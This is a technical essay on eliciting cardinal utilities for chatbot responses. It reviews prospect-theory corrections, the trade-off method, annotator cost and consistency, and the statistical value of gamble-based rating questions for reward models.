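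There is little outside evidence about how high the utilities should be. The Dutch national value for the mildest state is 0.876, far above the students' raw time trade-off value of 0.67, and correcting the students' value widened the difference. But the national values aren't corrected for loss aversion either, so they can't establish the right level. Lipman and colleagues suggest that their wording and their sample of young, healthy students contributed to the low values.

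In a later experiment, reported in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022) interviewed 150 members of the Dutch public about six health states, using only time trade-offs. They then showed participants the values implied by their answers and let them change any that seemed wrong. Depending on the health state, 38% to 69% of people left the value alone, and those who changed it lowered it more often than they raised it.

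The corrections usually lowered the values more than people's own adjustments did. For one fairly mild state, the average was 0.80 from the original answers, 0.76 after people adjusted them and about 0.70 after correction. The formula may overcorrect, or people may have stayed too close to the number they had just seen. The researchers leave the question open and note that it is debatable whether people have "true" utilities at all.

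Loss aversion caused all of the downward shift in this experiment. Some people valued later years less and others valued them more, but these differences roughly cancelled out on average.

### Parameters and reference points vary

Parameters that describe a group well on average can still be wrong for individual raters. In the student experiment, the middle half of the loss-aversion estimates ran from 1.00 to 3.52. With Tversky and Kahneman's decision weights, an indifference point of 90% implies a u(B) of 0.81 for a rater at the lower end of this range and 0.54 for a rater at the upper end. A developer who used the median of 2 for everyone would get 0.68, which is close to the two raters' average but wrong by about 0.13 for each of them.

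Demographic information is unlikely to help a developer correct for loss aversion. In the 2022 interviews, Lipman and colleagues found that age, sex, education, income and their other background measures together did not significantly predict it. A developer would have to measure loss aversion in each rater or accept the error.

The weights also differ between studies. The students' median weighting parameters were 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses, much closer to 1 (no distortion) than 0.61 and 0.69. With these parameters and λ = 2, the indifference point of 90% gives u(B) = 0.77 instead of 0.65. We don't know which set better describes people judging chatbot responses, or whether either does.

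The reference point matters as much as the parameters, and nobody observes it directly. In the warfarin question, a rater might think of the excellent answer A as what the patient deserves. B and C are then both losses, λ cancels out, and u(B) is 1 − w−(0.1), or 0.83. With the same parameters and indifference point, u(B) is 0.65 if the rater's reference point is B and 0.71 if it is C. Lipman and colleagues assumed in 2019 that people take the certain outcome as their reference point. Some earlier research supports this assumption, but they acknowledge evidence that people sometimes use full health instead.

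In the 2022 interviews, the ​corrected values can depend heavily on the assumed reference point. For states that people considered worse than death, the interviewers used a version of the time trade-off that added ten healthy years before ten years of illness. The average raw value of the worst state was −0.68. The corrected value was −0.94 if people's reference point was the whole sequence of healthy years and illness, and −3.41 if it was the ten healthy years alone.

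Prospect theory might also be the wrong model for some gambles. Cooper and colleagues refitted their British participants' choices between life situations with probability weighting, and the model fitted no better than expected utility. Some of their gambles had a chance of loss as low as one in a million, but they found no study that had measured decision weights below 1%, so they had to extrapolate. Their weighting function gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of about 0.002, while Tversky and Kahneman's formula for gains gives about 0.0002. At 10%, the weights are much closer, at 0.23 and 0.19 respectively.

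A correction treats part of the rater's answer as a mistake. She said she was indifferent between B and the gamble, but a corrected u(B) of 0.65 implies that the gamble is better by 0.25. If she overestimated the 10% risk, overruling her may be reasonable. But she may believe that harming a patient who could have had a safe answer is especially bad, in which case the correction removes part of her values. Cooper and colleagues similarly object that, in public policy, replacing people's stated choices with a statistical model's account of their preferences raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

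Policymakers have mostly kept to expected utility. Henstock, Wong and colleagues (2022) reviewed the time trade-off literature in *Behavioral Theories That Have Influenced the Way Health State Preferences Are Elicited* and found that alternatives to expected utility took longer to enter it than some other ideas from economics, such as effects of the order of events.

### What a reward learner would have to estimate

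To correct for both distortions, a developer could replace the expected rewards in the lottery loss with prospect theory's values. If the certain option B is the reference point, the probability that a rater chooses it over the gamble becomes

P(B over gamble) = σ(λ × w−(1 − p) × (r(B) − r(C)) − w+(p) × (r(A) − r(B)))

where σ is the logistic function. With λ = 1 and undistorted probabilities, this reduces to the earlier formula. The developer would use the weights and λ only to interpret the rater's answers. When training the language model itself, she would average the fitted rewards with the true probabilities. (Some methods instead build prospect theory into the objective that the model maximises.)

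The formula requires estimates of the rewards, λ, the two weighting functions and the reference point. Gambles between A, B and C can't identify all of these, even with more raters or more values of p, because λ and the gap r(B) − r(C) appear only as a product. Halving one and doubling the other leaves every prediction unchanged. Ordinary comparisons could separate λ from the gap, but only by relying on the Bradley-Terry assumption about noise.

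Adding a fourth response, D, that is worse than C could help. If a rater chooses between C for certain and a gamble between B and D, the step from C to B counts as a gain instead of a loss. If the decision weights are known, three overlapping gambles would be enough to estimate λ and the relative sizes of the gaps. This again assumes that the reference point is always the certain option.

Health researchers avoid this problem by measuring λ with years of life, which have a natural unit. The 2022 interviews used three questions about even-chance gambles. For example, a person might find a gamble between gaining 5 years and losing 3 just acceptable. She might then say that an even chance of gaining 5 years or nothing is as good as gaining 2 for certain, and that an even chance of losing 3 years or nothing is as bad as losing 1 for certain. Since the gain and the loss balanced in the first gamble,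 the decision weights cancel out and a gain of 2 years must balance a loss of 1, so λ is 2.

A developer could ask the same questions about money or minutes of a user's time, but she would then have to assume that raters react to a worse response as strongly as to losing money or time. Lipman and colleagues apply loss aversion only to years of life because they regard it as undefined for health states, which, like chatbot responses, have no natural units.

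Estimating the weighting functions takes more questions. The student experiment measured weights at five probabilities for gains and five for losses, as part of a session of about 55 minutes. A developer could ask each rater fewer questions and fit a statistical model that combines her answers with the group's average, though this would pull the estimates for unusual raters towards the average. A developer could also measure utility without estimating the weights, for example with the trade-off method, which Lipman and colleagues used to measure the students' utility for years of life.

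If none of this is feasible, the developer can still check whether the correction would change a decision. In the running example, B has a utility of 0.90 before correction and 0.65 after it. Suppose a model gives C some of the time and A the rest. On both estimates, it is better than a model that always gives B if it gives C less than 10% of the time, and worse if it gives C more than 35% of the time. The choice between the two models depends on the correction only when the rate of C is between 10% and 35%.

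## Can utilities be measured without relying on how people weigh probabilities?

Correcting for probability weighting requires an estimate of each rater's decision weights, which vary between people and between studies. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) proposed the trade-off method, which does not need this estimate. A respondent compares pairs of gambles that use the same probability throughout, and her decision weights cancel out when the researcher combines the answers.

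### The trade-off method with money

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a woman's utility for money rises above $100. The researcher fixes a probability of 50% and two reference outcomes, $16 and $36, which stay the same in every question. The first question offers two gambles:

- a 50% chance of $100, otherwise $36
- a 50% chance of x1, otherwise $16

The second gamble pays $20 less if she is unlucky, so x1 has to be more than $100 to make up for it. The researcher varies x1 until she finds the gambles equally good, say at $144. The next question puts her answer where the $100 was:

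- a 50% chance of $144, otherwise $36
- a 50% chance of x2, otherwise $16

Suppose she now needs x2 to be $196. The steps from $100 to $144 and from $144 to $196 each make up for getting $16 instead of $36, so they must be equal in utility.

To see this in symbols, let x0 be the starting amount and let r and R be the lower and higher reference outcomes. Let w be the weight she gives to the first outcome in each gamble and v the weight she gives to the second. Her two answers mean that

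w × u(x1) + v × u(r) = w × u(x0) + v × u(R)

w × u(x2) + v × u(r) = w × u(x1) + v × u(R)

Rearranging gives

w × (u(x1) − u(x0)) = v × (u(R) − u(r))

w × (u(x2) − u(x1)) = v × (u(R) − u(r))

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal. Dividing by w leaves

u(x2) − u(x1) = u(x1) − u(x0)

The researcher can continue to x3, x4 and so on, up to xn. If u(x0) = 0 and u(xn) = 1, then u(xj) = j/n.

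Someone whose utility is the square root of the amount and who doesn't distort probabilities would give the answers of $144 and $196. Her utilities for $100, $144 and $196 are 10, 12 and 14. If she instead gave the first outcome a weight of 0.4 and the second a weight of 0.6, she would answer $169 and $256, which have utilities of 13 and 16, so the steps are still equal. With these weights, a certainty equivalent would be misleading. She would find $154 for certain about as good as an even chance of $256 or $100, so expected utility would put $154 halfway between $100 and $256 in utility, although the true halfway point is $169.

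The cancellation requires w and v to stay the same from one question to the next. In cumulative prospect theory, the weights depend on which outcome of a gamble is better and on whether the outcomes are gains or losses. The reference outcomes therefore have to be worse than every amount in the sequence, or better than every amount, and the sequence can't cross from losses to gains. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007) explain in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* that the method measures utility for gains and losses separately. It can't show how much more a loss matters than a gain, and Lipman and colleagues needed an extra stage in their student experiment to connect the two scales.

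Because the weights cancel, nobody has to know the probability. The gambles can depend on an event such as an operation succeeding or a market rising, or on one that will "probably" happen, as long as the respondent treats the event as equally likely each time.

### Results for years of life and money

Wakker and Deneffe tested the method without giving exact probabilities, which they expected to make it harder. They asked 54 students and medical residents to imagine having symptoms that could come from either of two diseases, and to choose between two operations. If they had the first disease, the common operation would give them 5 more years of life and the new one 2. If they had the second, the common operation would give them 6. Each person stated how many years the new operation would have to give for the second disease to make the two operations equally good overall. That answer replaced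 the 6 in the next question.

The researchers excluded nine people for missing or contradictory answers, and four more because no number of years would have made the last pair of options equal. The average sequence for the other 41 was 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps get longer, which means later years add less utility than earlier ones.

A second experiment asked 42 finance researchers and economics students about investments whose returns depended on an election, and kept the answers of 36. In both experiments, some or most of the participants then valued the same amounts by the standard gamble, with the first amount in the sequence at 0 and the last at 1:

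| Amount | Trade-off method | Standard gamble, years of life | Standard gamble, money |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| x2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| x3 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The standard gamble gave significantly higher utilities in every row, and the difference was especially large for years of life. If expected utility were correct, this would mean people's utility for life curves much more sharply than their utility for money. But the trade-off sequences showed only mild curvature, about the same in both experiments. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that people's extra caution about years of life comes from larger departures from expected utility.

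Probability weighting may not explain the whole difference. With Tversky and Kahneman's decision weights, the three average standard gamble answers for years of life become 0.44, 0.53 and 0.68, which are closer to the trade-off values but still not equally spaced. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people who answer in probabilities focus more on probabilities, and so worry more about the risk. Only 20 people gave these answers, and they always answered the trade-off questions first, so the order of the tasks may also have had an effect.

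Sixteen of 81 participants added the same amount at every step of the trade-off questions. Wakker and Deneffe point out that this is an easy way to answer without thinking about each question. Anyone who answered this way would seem to have linear utility.

### Recovering the decision weights

Once a researcher has the utilities, they can measure the weights by asking further questions. The woman who answered $169 and $256 has a utility of 0 for $100, 0.5 for $169 and 1 for $256. Suppose she finds $169 for certain as good as a 62% chance of $256, with $100 otherwise. The gamble's utility is w(0.62), and it must equal the utility of $169, so w(0.62) is 0.5. More amounts from the sequence would give more points on her weighting function.

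In *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, Abdellaoui (2000) used this order of measurement for monetary gains and losses, without assuming a formula for utility or probability weighting. The utilities and weights had the same general shapes as in Tversky and Kahneman's formulas, and the weights were generally higher for losses than for gains. Abdellaoui, Vossman and Weber later extended the approach to events without stated probabilities in *Choice-Based Elicitation and Decomposition of Decision Weights for Gains and Losses*, using certainty equivalents for the second step.

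A developer who wants to keep using standard gambles could measure each rater's decision weights with money and use them to correct the rater's answers about responses. But this assumes that people weight probabilities the same way for money and for responses, and the difference between years of life and money in the table suggests they may not.

### Chained answers

Each answer in the trade-off method becomes part of the next question, so a mistake affects all later answers. If the woman with undistorted weights says $150 instead of $144, her next two correct answers are about $203 and $264 instead of $196 and $256. Only the first step in utility is the wrong size, but all the later amounts are too high. If the errors are independent and equally large, Wakker and Deneffe expect the error in the ninth amount to be three times the error in the first.

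The researcher can look for mistakes by changing the reference outcomes. For example, the woman should find an even chance of $144 or nothing as good as an even chance of $100 or $4. She should then also find an even chance of $196 or nothing as good as an even chance of $144 or $4. If she doesn't, at least one of her answers is wrong or her choices don't follow the theory.

Chaining also gives people a reason to misreport when the gambles are real. Suppose the researcher will draw one question at random and play the gamble the respondent prefers. A respondent who answers $400 instead of her true $144 may end up with the worse gamble if the first question is drawn. But the second question will now offer her an even chance of $400 instead of $144. A respondent who understands this can gain by exaggerating early answers. Hypothetical questions remove this incentive, but they also remove any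 reward for answering carefully.

The method also takes more work than the alternatives. It needs one more indifference point than the standard gamble to measure the same number of utilities, because the standard gamble treats probabilities as known. Both options are gambles, and participants initially found such questions harder. Researchers also can't choose where the sequence will end, so for four people in the life experiment it went beyond a plausible number of years.

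### Pairing a response with a waiting time

Wakker and Deneffe note that the outcomes don't have to be numbers, but an outcome must be available at each point where the respondent would be indifferent. Money meets this condition but chatbot responses don't, which also makes certainty equivalents hard to use with them.

A developer could get around this by pairing each response with something that does vary finely, such as a waiting time. Suppose a user needs a cover letter, and the developer wants her utility for an adequate letter on a scale from a poor one to an excellent one. The first stage measures how bad different waits are for her. She will get the adequate letter in every case, and the wait depends on whether the server is busy:

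- 10 minutes if the server is busy, otherwise 5 minutes
- t1 minutes if the server is busy, otherwise 2 minutes

Suppose she is indifferent when t1 is 15. The 15 then replaces the 10, and her later answers are 25 and 45. By the same algebra, the steps from 10 to 15, 15 to 25 and 25 to 45 minutes are equally bad. Neither the user nor the developer has to know how often the server is busy.

The second stage uses no gambles. The user says that an excellent letter after 25 minutes is as good as an adequate one after 10, so the improvement from adequate to excellent is worth two steps. She also says that an adequate letter after 45 minutes is as good as a poor one after 10, so the improvement from poor to adequate is worth three steps. The adequate letter therefore has a utility of 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. If the developer had counted minutes instead of steps, the improvements would have been worth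 15 and 35, and the utility would have been 0.7.

The calculation assumes that the value of a letter and the cost of waiting for it are separable:

U(letter, wait) = u(letter) − c(wait)

The term c(wait) is how much the wait lowers utility, and it has to be the same whichever letter arrives. This could easily be false. If a deadline is approaching, a long wait matters more for a poor letter because the user needs time to fix it.

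A developer can test the assumption that the value of the letter is added to the utility of the wait. An excellent letter after 25 minutes was as good as an adequate one after 10. Adding one step to each wait should preserve the match, so an excellent letter after 45 minutes should be as good as an adequate one after 15. Repeating the first stage with excellent letters would be a weaker test, because the sequence of waits would be the same for every letter even if the value of the letter multiplied the utility of the wait.

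Health economists multiply the quality of health by its duration when they calculate QALYs, and Lipman and colleagues keep this assumption in their corrections. A product makes sense there because the state of health doesn't matter if it lasts for no time. It would also make sense to multiply the quality of a response by the number of users who receive it, since quality doesn't matter if nobody gets the response. However, a product requires a true zero for quality, perhaps the value of giving no response. The dangerous warfarin answer would fall below that zero, and giving it to more users would make things worse, so the developer would need separate questions for harmful responses.

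The adjustable quantity could also be money, and the second stage would then measure willingness to pay. The first stage may be unnecessary in that case, because utility is close to linear for moderate amounts of money. Experiments would be needed to tell whether it is also close to linear for moderate waits.

Waiting times would be much less suitable for the warfarin question. If u(B) is 0.9, the improvement from C to B is nine times as large as that from B to A. A sequence with steps the size of the smaller improvement would need at least nine links to span the larger one, and the errors would accumulate. The separability assumption is also doubtful, because a patient in pain might take the ibuprofen before a safe answer arrived.

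Even for cover letters, the method removes the effect of probability weighting but not of loss aversion. In the second stage, a user who thinks of the adequate letter after 10 minutes as already hers may treat any longer wait as a loss. The longest wait she would accept for the excellent letter would then be too short. The same problem affects the time trade-off in health.

### Agreement with direct judgments of strength

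Asking people which improvement is larger would be simpler. Economists have traditionally distrusted such judgments because they don't involve a choice. Wakker and Deneffe add that even someone who follows expected utility perfectly might give ratings that rank outcomes correctly but misstate the differences in utility between them.

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) compared the two approaches in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*. They interviewed 50 economics students in France and kept the data from 47. The trade-off questions started at 5,000 francs and continued for six steps. They used a one-third chance of the larger prize and reference outcomes of 1,000 and 2,000 francs. On average, the first step ended at 8,048 francs and the sixth at 26,810.

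The students also judged strength of preference directly, without gambles. Starting from a first increase in money, they stated the amount that would make the next increase feel equally large, then repeated this for further increases. Their final amount averaged 30,161 francs. On average, all five stated amounts were 4% to 12% higher than the matching trade-off amounts, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The two utility curves also had similar shapes.

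This agreement might not mean much, because the tasks have a similar structure. In the trade-off questions, each improvement has to make up for the same drop in the other outcome, which is close to asking whether the improvements feel equally large. The students could also have used the same shortcut in both tasks. Abdellaoui and colleagues therefore asked 34 of them for certainty equivalents as well.

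When the chance of the higher prize was one third, the utilities from certainty equivalents agreed with those from the other two methods. They needed no correction, because people on average give a probability of one third about its true weight. When the chance was two thirds, the uncorrected utilities differed significantly from those of the other methods. The students valued a two-thirds chance of their highest trade-off amount, with 5,000 francs otherwise, at an average of 13,329 francs for certain. Expected utility gives that sum a utility of 0.67, but the trade-off sequence reached 0.67 only at about 18,000 francs. Earlier research suggested that people give two thirds a weight of about 0.51. Using that weight lowers the utility of 13,329 francs to about 0.51, which the trade-off sequence reached at about 14,500 francs. After this correction, none of the methods differed significantly.

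These results support correcting risky choices for probability weighting, at least for group averages. They don't test the correction for loss aversion, because every amount was a gain. Analyses of individual students gave no significant results. The amounts students stated varied about equally in the two tasks, but the utility curves fitted to each student's answers varied much more for the direct judgments. The prizes were hypothetical because the researchers needed sums large enough for utility to curve. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a similar health study in which direct judgments about time spent with migraine agreed with certainty equivalents once the researchers accounted for prospect theory.

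If the agreement also holds for chatbot responses, a developer could get cardinal information without gambles by asking raters whether the improvement from C to B is larger than the improvement from B to A. A rater who says yes puts u(B) above 0.5. Having raters rank the gaps between more responses of different quality would narrow the range further, and nothing would have to vary continuously.

The developer would first need to check that the judgments agree with choices about responses, because the evidence so far comes from money and health. Cover letters would be a convenient place to start. In the example, the user's waiting times give the adequate letter a utility of 0.6, so she should also judge the improvement from poor to adequate as the larger one.

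## How difficult and costly are these judgments for annotators?

Raters may take longer to answer gamble questions than ordinary comparisons, and they may answer them less consistently or misunderstand them. Collecting more answers averages out inconsistency, but it doesn't help if many raters misunderstand the question in the same way.

### Time per answer

The closest evidence from language models comes from CardinalPrefs, a dataset that Whitfill and Slocum built from stated willingness to pay. Five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labeling experience, judged over 25,000 pairs of responses. For most pairs, they marked the better response and entered the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the worse one. For others, they valued the improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement. The labelers said giving a number made each item take roughly 6–10% longer.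 At their average pay of about $15 an hour, a two-minute comparison would cost about 50 cents, so the number would add 3 to 5 cents.

That figure is the labelers' impression, not a measurement. A gamble would probably add more, because the rater has to read three responses instead of two and then think about a probability. If reading takes most of the time, a gamble between unfamiliar responses takes about one and a half times as long as an ordinary comparison. A rater who has just compared the same responses would need extra time only to think about the probability.

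Experiments with shorter descriptions give rough upper limits on how long each judgment took. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) asked people for 28 valuations. The median session lasted 27.5 minutes, including the instructions and a final survey, or just under a minute per valuation. Cooper and colleagues asked for up to 12 series of choices between life situations. Their unsupervised participants took 23 minutes on average, including the rest of the survey, or just under two minutes per series.

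### What the CardinalPrefs labels are worth

Quick labels are useful only if they are informative. Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the stated payments and another on only the order of the responses, using DPO. They compared the reward gaps implied by each model with the payments for held-out pairs. The mean squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on payments.

This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only that model was trained to minimise squared error against payments. Suppose the payments were noise with a variance of 1. A model that always predicted zero would have a mean squared error of 1, while one that predicted unrelated gaps with the same variance would have an error of 2. The first model's error would be 50% lower even though the payments contained no information. A fairer test would compare how well each model's gaps correlate with the payments.

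Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the distribution of payments contradicts the Bradley-Terry model because it is more peaked than a logistic curve. But that model's logistic distribution describes the errors in judging a given pair, not how the true gaps vary between pairs.

The trained models provide more direct evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how important each improvement was and classified it as one of substance or style. The Arena-Hard benchmark counts wins against GPT-4.

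| Measure | Trained on order only | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by rated importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, substantive improvements only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, stylistic improvements only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The payments seem to have moved training away from style and towards substance, as intended. But both models were close to chance overall, and the results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the payment-trained model ranked 65% of pairs correctly and the other model ranked 50% correctly. With a stronger penalty, both ranked 34% correctly. Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for these results. Their earlier test, in which payments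 identified the labelers' preferred model more often than ordinary comparisons did, is better evidence that the labels are useful.

None of this shows that people can judge gambles between responses, because the labelers never considered a probability. They also never paid the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that real and hypothetical payments usually don't differ greatly, but that research concerned other goods. They assume that utility is linear in money, so an improvement worth $10 counts ten times as much as one worth $1. This is doubtful for the warfarin question, because what a labeler would pay to avoid dangerous advice depends partly on what she can afford.

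### How consistent are ordinary comparisons?

Annotators' answers about gambles will be noisy, but so are ordinary comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected judgments from people who compared two responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 51 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

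With so few judgments, the 68% could easily be wrong by ten percentage points in either direction, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Personalised responses may also be harder to compare than factual ones. Still, the result suggests how much noise a developer should expect. If a person chooses one response with probability P each time, and her errors are independent, she agrees with herself with probability

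P² + (1 − P)²

This equals 0.68 when P is 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, P = 0.8 corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4.

In CardinalPrefs, different labelers agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set. The two studies used different pairs, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, disagreement between raters can come from inconsistency within each rater as well as from different values.

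The literature searches described earlier found no comparable retest for gambles between chatbot responses. A developer could measure how much noise the probabilities add by retesting annotators on both these gambles and ordinary comparisons of the same responses.

### Does difficulty cause the distortions blamed on risk?

When people find a question hard, they may settle for an answer near the middle of the scale. This could produce what looks like probability weighting, even in people with ordinary attitudes to risk.

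Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, tested this idea in experiments with more than 3,000 people. In one experiment, 500 people named the certain sum they valued as much as a chance of winning $15 to $25. They then said how sure they were that their true valuation lay within 50 cents of that sum. In the experiments on gambles, people expressed some doubt about more than 80% of their answers. The more doubt they expressed, the less their valuations changed with the probability of winning. When they expressed no doubt, the median answer showed almost no probability weighting.

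People who are unsure might differ from others in many ways, so Enke and Graeber also made the tasks harder by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions or splitting a gamble into several stages. People became less certain, and their answers moved further towards the middle. Prospect theory with fixed decision weights doesn't predict this change.

Enke and Graeber describe the average answer as a mixture:

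average answer = a × (answer without noise) + (1 − a) × default

The default is the answer someone would give without thinking, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the task gets harder. Suppose someone has linear utility for money and would value a 90% chance of $25 at $22.50 if she had no difficulty. With a default of $12.50 and a = 0.75, she says $20 on average (0.75 × $22.50 + 0.25 × $12.50). Under expected utility, that answer implies that $20 has a utility of 0.9, but its true utility is 0.8 on a scale where $0 is 0 and $25 is 1.

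If the same rule applies to the standard gamble, the error goes the other way. A rater with u(B) = 0.9 and a default of 50% would report an average indifference point of 80%, so the estimate of u(B) would be too low. Correcting this answer with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, taking B as the reference point, would lower the estimate further, to about 0.51. A developer therefore needs to know whether a distortion comes from risk attitudes or from the difficulty of the judgment before correcting for it.

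### The dispute over riskless gambles

Oprea tried to separate risk from difficulty by removing the risk. Each question described 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, participants would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the riskless version, which he calls a mirror, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes. In this example that is $22.50 for certain, so valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake.

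The 184 participants in the main experiment misvalued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries. They paid too much for mirrors with a few full boxes and too little for mirrors with many. The pattern usually attributed to probability weighting was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns strongly in one task tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concludes that much of what economists attribute to risk preferences is error caused by complexity.

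Uri Simonsohn argues on the research methods blog Data Colada that the experiment itself confused people. In his reanalysis with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu, 75% of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. The median participant among the other 25% valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Of all participants, 21% gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

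Random answers could explain why the confused participants seemed to follow prospect theory. A 10% chance of $25 has an average payoff of $2.50, and most of the possible answers are higher than that, so a person who answers at random will usually overvalue it. The same person will usually undervalue a 90% chance of $25, because most of the possible answers are lower than its average payoff of $22.50.

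In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) responds that the median is a poor summary of the data and that his findings still hold in the error-free group if one looks at the mean. But a mean can be far from the typical answer if a minority remain confused, and 12.4% of the error-free group were still incoherent. Oprea cites a follow-up experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical simple choices about lotteries and mirrors, but Data Colada describes one by Wu that found large differences.

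The reanalysis is a strong objection to using Oprea's data to explain earlier results, because his participants were much more confused than those in earlier studies. But it also supports the narrower point, which both sides accept, that errors can look like probability weighting. Annotators reading three long responses might well be closer to Oprea's participants than to people choosing between two sums of money.

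The question format affects how much random answers distort the results. Suppose 80% of raters give an indifference point of 90%, and 20% pick a number at random between 0 and 100%. The average falls to 82%, but the median stays at 90%. With yes/no questions, random clicks pull the share choosing B towards one half. This doesn't change the probability at which raters split evenly, but it can still bias a fitted reward model if most of the questions lie on one side of that probability.

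### Understanding and numeracy in health surveys

Standard gambles about health are probably closer to the warfarin question than gambles over money. Robinson and colleagues asked participants how well they had understood after reading an explanation and completing a practice task. About 65% said fully, 32% partly and 3% not at all, and 56% found the task difficult or a little difficult. The true rate of misunderstanding could be higher, since these are people's own reports and the choice lists hid any contradictions. Robinson and colleagues also cite an earlier time trade-off survey about epilepsy whose estimate came from only seven people because most participants didn't understand the task.

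Cooper and colleagues did more to make the task easier. They illustrated probabilities with pictograms, compared them with familiar risks, hid unchanged information and highlighted changes. Even so, 17% of participants left at least one of the main gambles undecided. Some said they lacked context or were uncomfortable with choices about death, problems that better explanations of probability wouldn't have solved. When the researchers excluded gambles that could be fatal, the share of participants who completed everything rose to 90%.

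Cooper and colleagues also found that 5.1% of people rated the life situations in an illogical order. A standard model of choice fitted only 53% of participants well. Poor fit may reflect misunderstanding, carelessness, or preferences that the model can't represent.

Neither figure isolates the effect of numeracy. Oprea gave his participants three puzzles with tempting wrong answers and asked about their technical education. According to Data Colada, people with higher scores or a technical background showed weaker distortions. This could mean that numerate people make fewer errors of the kind Oprea describes, or just that they answer less randomly. Either explanation is a reason to include comprehension questions with known answers in annotation tasks, such as whether a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C is better than an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C.

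### Information per minute

The value of a gamble answer depends heavily on the probability in the question. Let k be the reward gap between the excellent answer A and the dangerous answer C. With the lottery loss, a rater chooses B over a gamble with chance p of A with probability

P = σ(k × (u(B) − p))

The standard measure of how much an answer narrows down an unknown number is its Fisher information. If k is known, the information about u(B) is

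I = k² × P × (1 − P)

After n such answers, the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√(n × I).

Suppose k is 10 and u(B) is 0.9. A is then one unit ahead of B, so a rater would choose A over B 73% of the time and agree with herself on a repeat 61% of the time, close to the retest figure for slight preferences. If an ordinary comparison takes one minute and a gamble takes one and a half, the results are:

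| Chance of A in the gamble | Chance of choosing B | Information per answer | Information per minute | Answers for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 226 |
| 70% | 88% | 10.5 | 7.0 | 38 |
| 90% | 50% | 25.0 | 16.7 | 16 |

An answer at the indifference point, 90%, gives about 14 times as much information as an answer at 50%. Raters may take longer over close calls, but the 90% question would be a worse use of their time only if it took more than about 14 times as long as the 50% question.

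Noisier answers reduce information more than slower ones do. If the gamble takes twice as long to judge, the information per minute halves. If probabilities confuse raters so much that k is effectively 5 instead of 10, the information at the indifference point falls by three quarters, to 6.25 per answer or 4.2 per minute.

Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, ordinary comparisons also provide information about u(B). If raters can compare only A, B and C, these comparisons provide at most about 0.8 per minute, because raters choose B over C so reliably that their choices reveal little about the size of the gap. If the developer has eight more responses, evenly spaced between C and B, raters can compare neighbours that are only one unit apart, and the best division of their time provides about 6.1 per minute. This is less than the 16.7 from a well-placed gamble, but more than the 4.2 from a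 gamble with twice the noise.

### When a few gambles are worth the time

A developer who trusts the logistic model and already has dense comparisons therefore gains little from asking about gambles. She has more reason to ask about them if she suspects that the choice percentages measure how easy a difference is to see instead of how much it matters, because more comparisons won't correct that error, even if they cost little.

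Suppose thousands of ordinary comparisons give an estimate of 0.68 for u(B), but the true value is 0.95. The developer is choosing between policy 1 (always B) and policy 2 (90% A, 10% C). With k = 10, a rater asked to choose between B for certain and a gamble with policy 2's odds would choose B 62% of the time if u(B) is 0.95 and 10% of the time if it is 0.68. If the developer gets ten independent answers and accepts 0.95 when at least four favour B, she will wrongly reject it about 4% of the time and wrongly accept it about 1% of the time. The ten answers take 15 minutes, which costs $3.75 at $15 an hour.

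Smaller differences take longer to detect. To tell 0.95 from 0.85 with a 5% chance of error either way, she would need just over 40 answers, which would take about an hour. Getting it right would also matter less, since choosing the wrong policy would lower expected utility by only 0.05.

Systematic errors limit how many gambles are worth asking about. If misunderstanding or attraction to certainty shifts the estimate of u(B) by 0.1, the typical error is about 0.14 after four answers at the indifference point, 0.11 after 16 and 0.10 after 100. After about 16 answers, the developer would do better to test raters' comprehension or try another question format.

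She can check the reward model as a whole by spreading a smaller number of gambles across many prompts, though she can't ask 16 about every prompt. If she has 10,000 ordinary comparisons that take a minute each, adding 500 gambles at a minute and a half each would increase the total time by 7.5%, about the same increase that the CardinalPrefs labelers reported for stating payments. Each gamble would use the probability at which the reward model predicts indifference, so about half the answers should favour the certain response if the model is right. If 70% did, the model would be undervaluing the middle responses by about 0.08 on average. The standard error would be about 0.01 if k is 10 for every prompt. Random clicks would make the undervaluation look smaller than it is.

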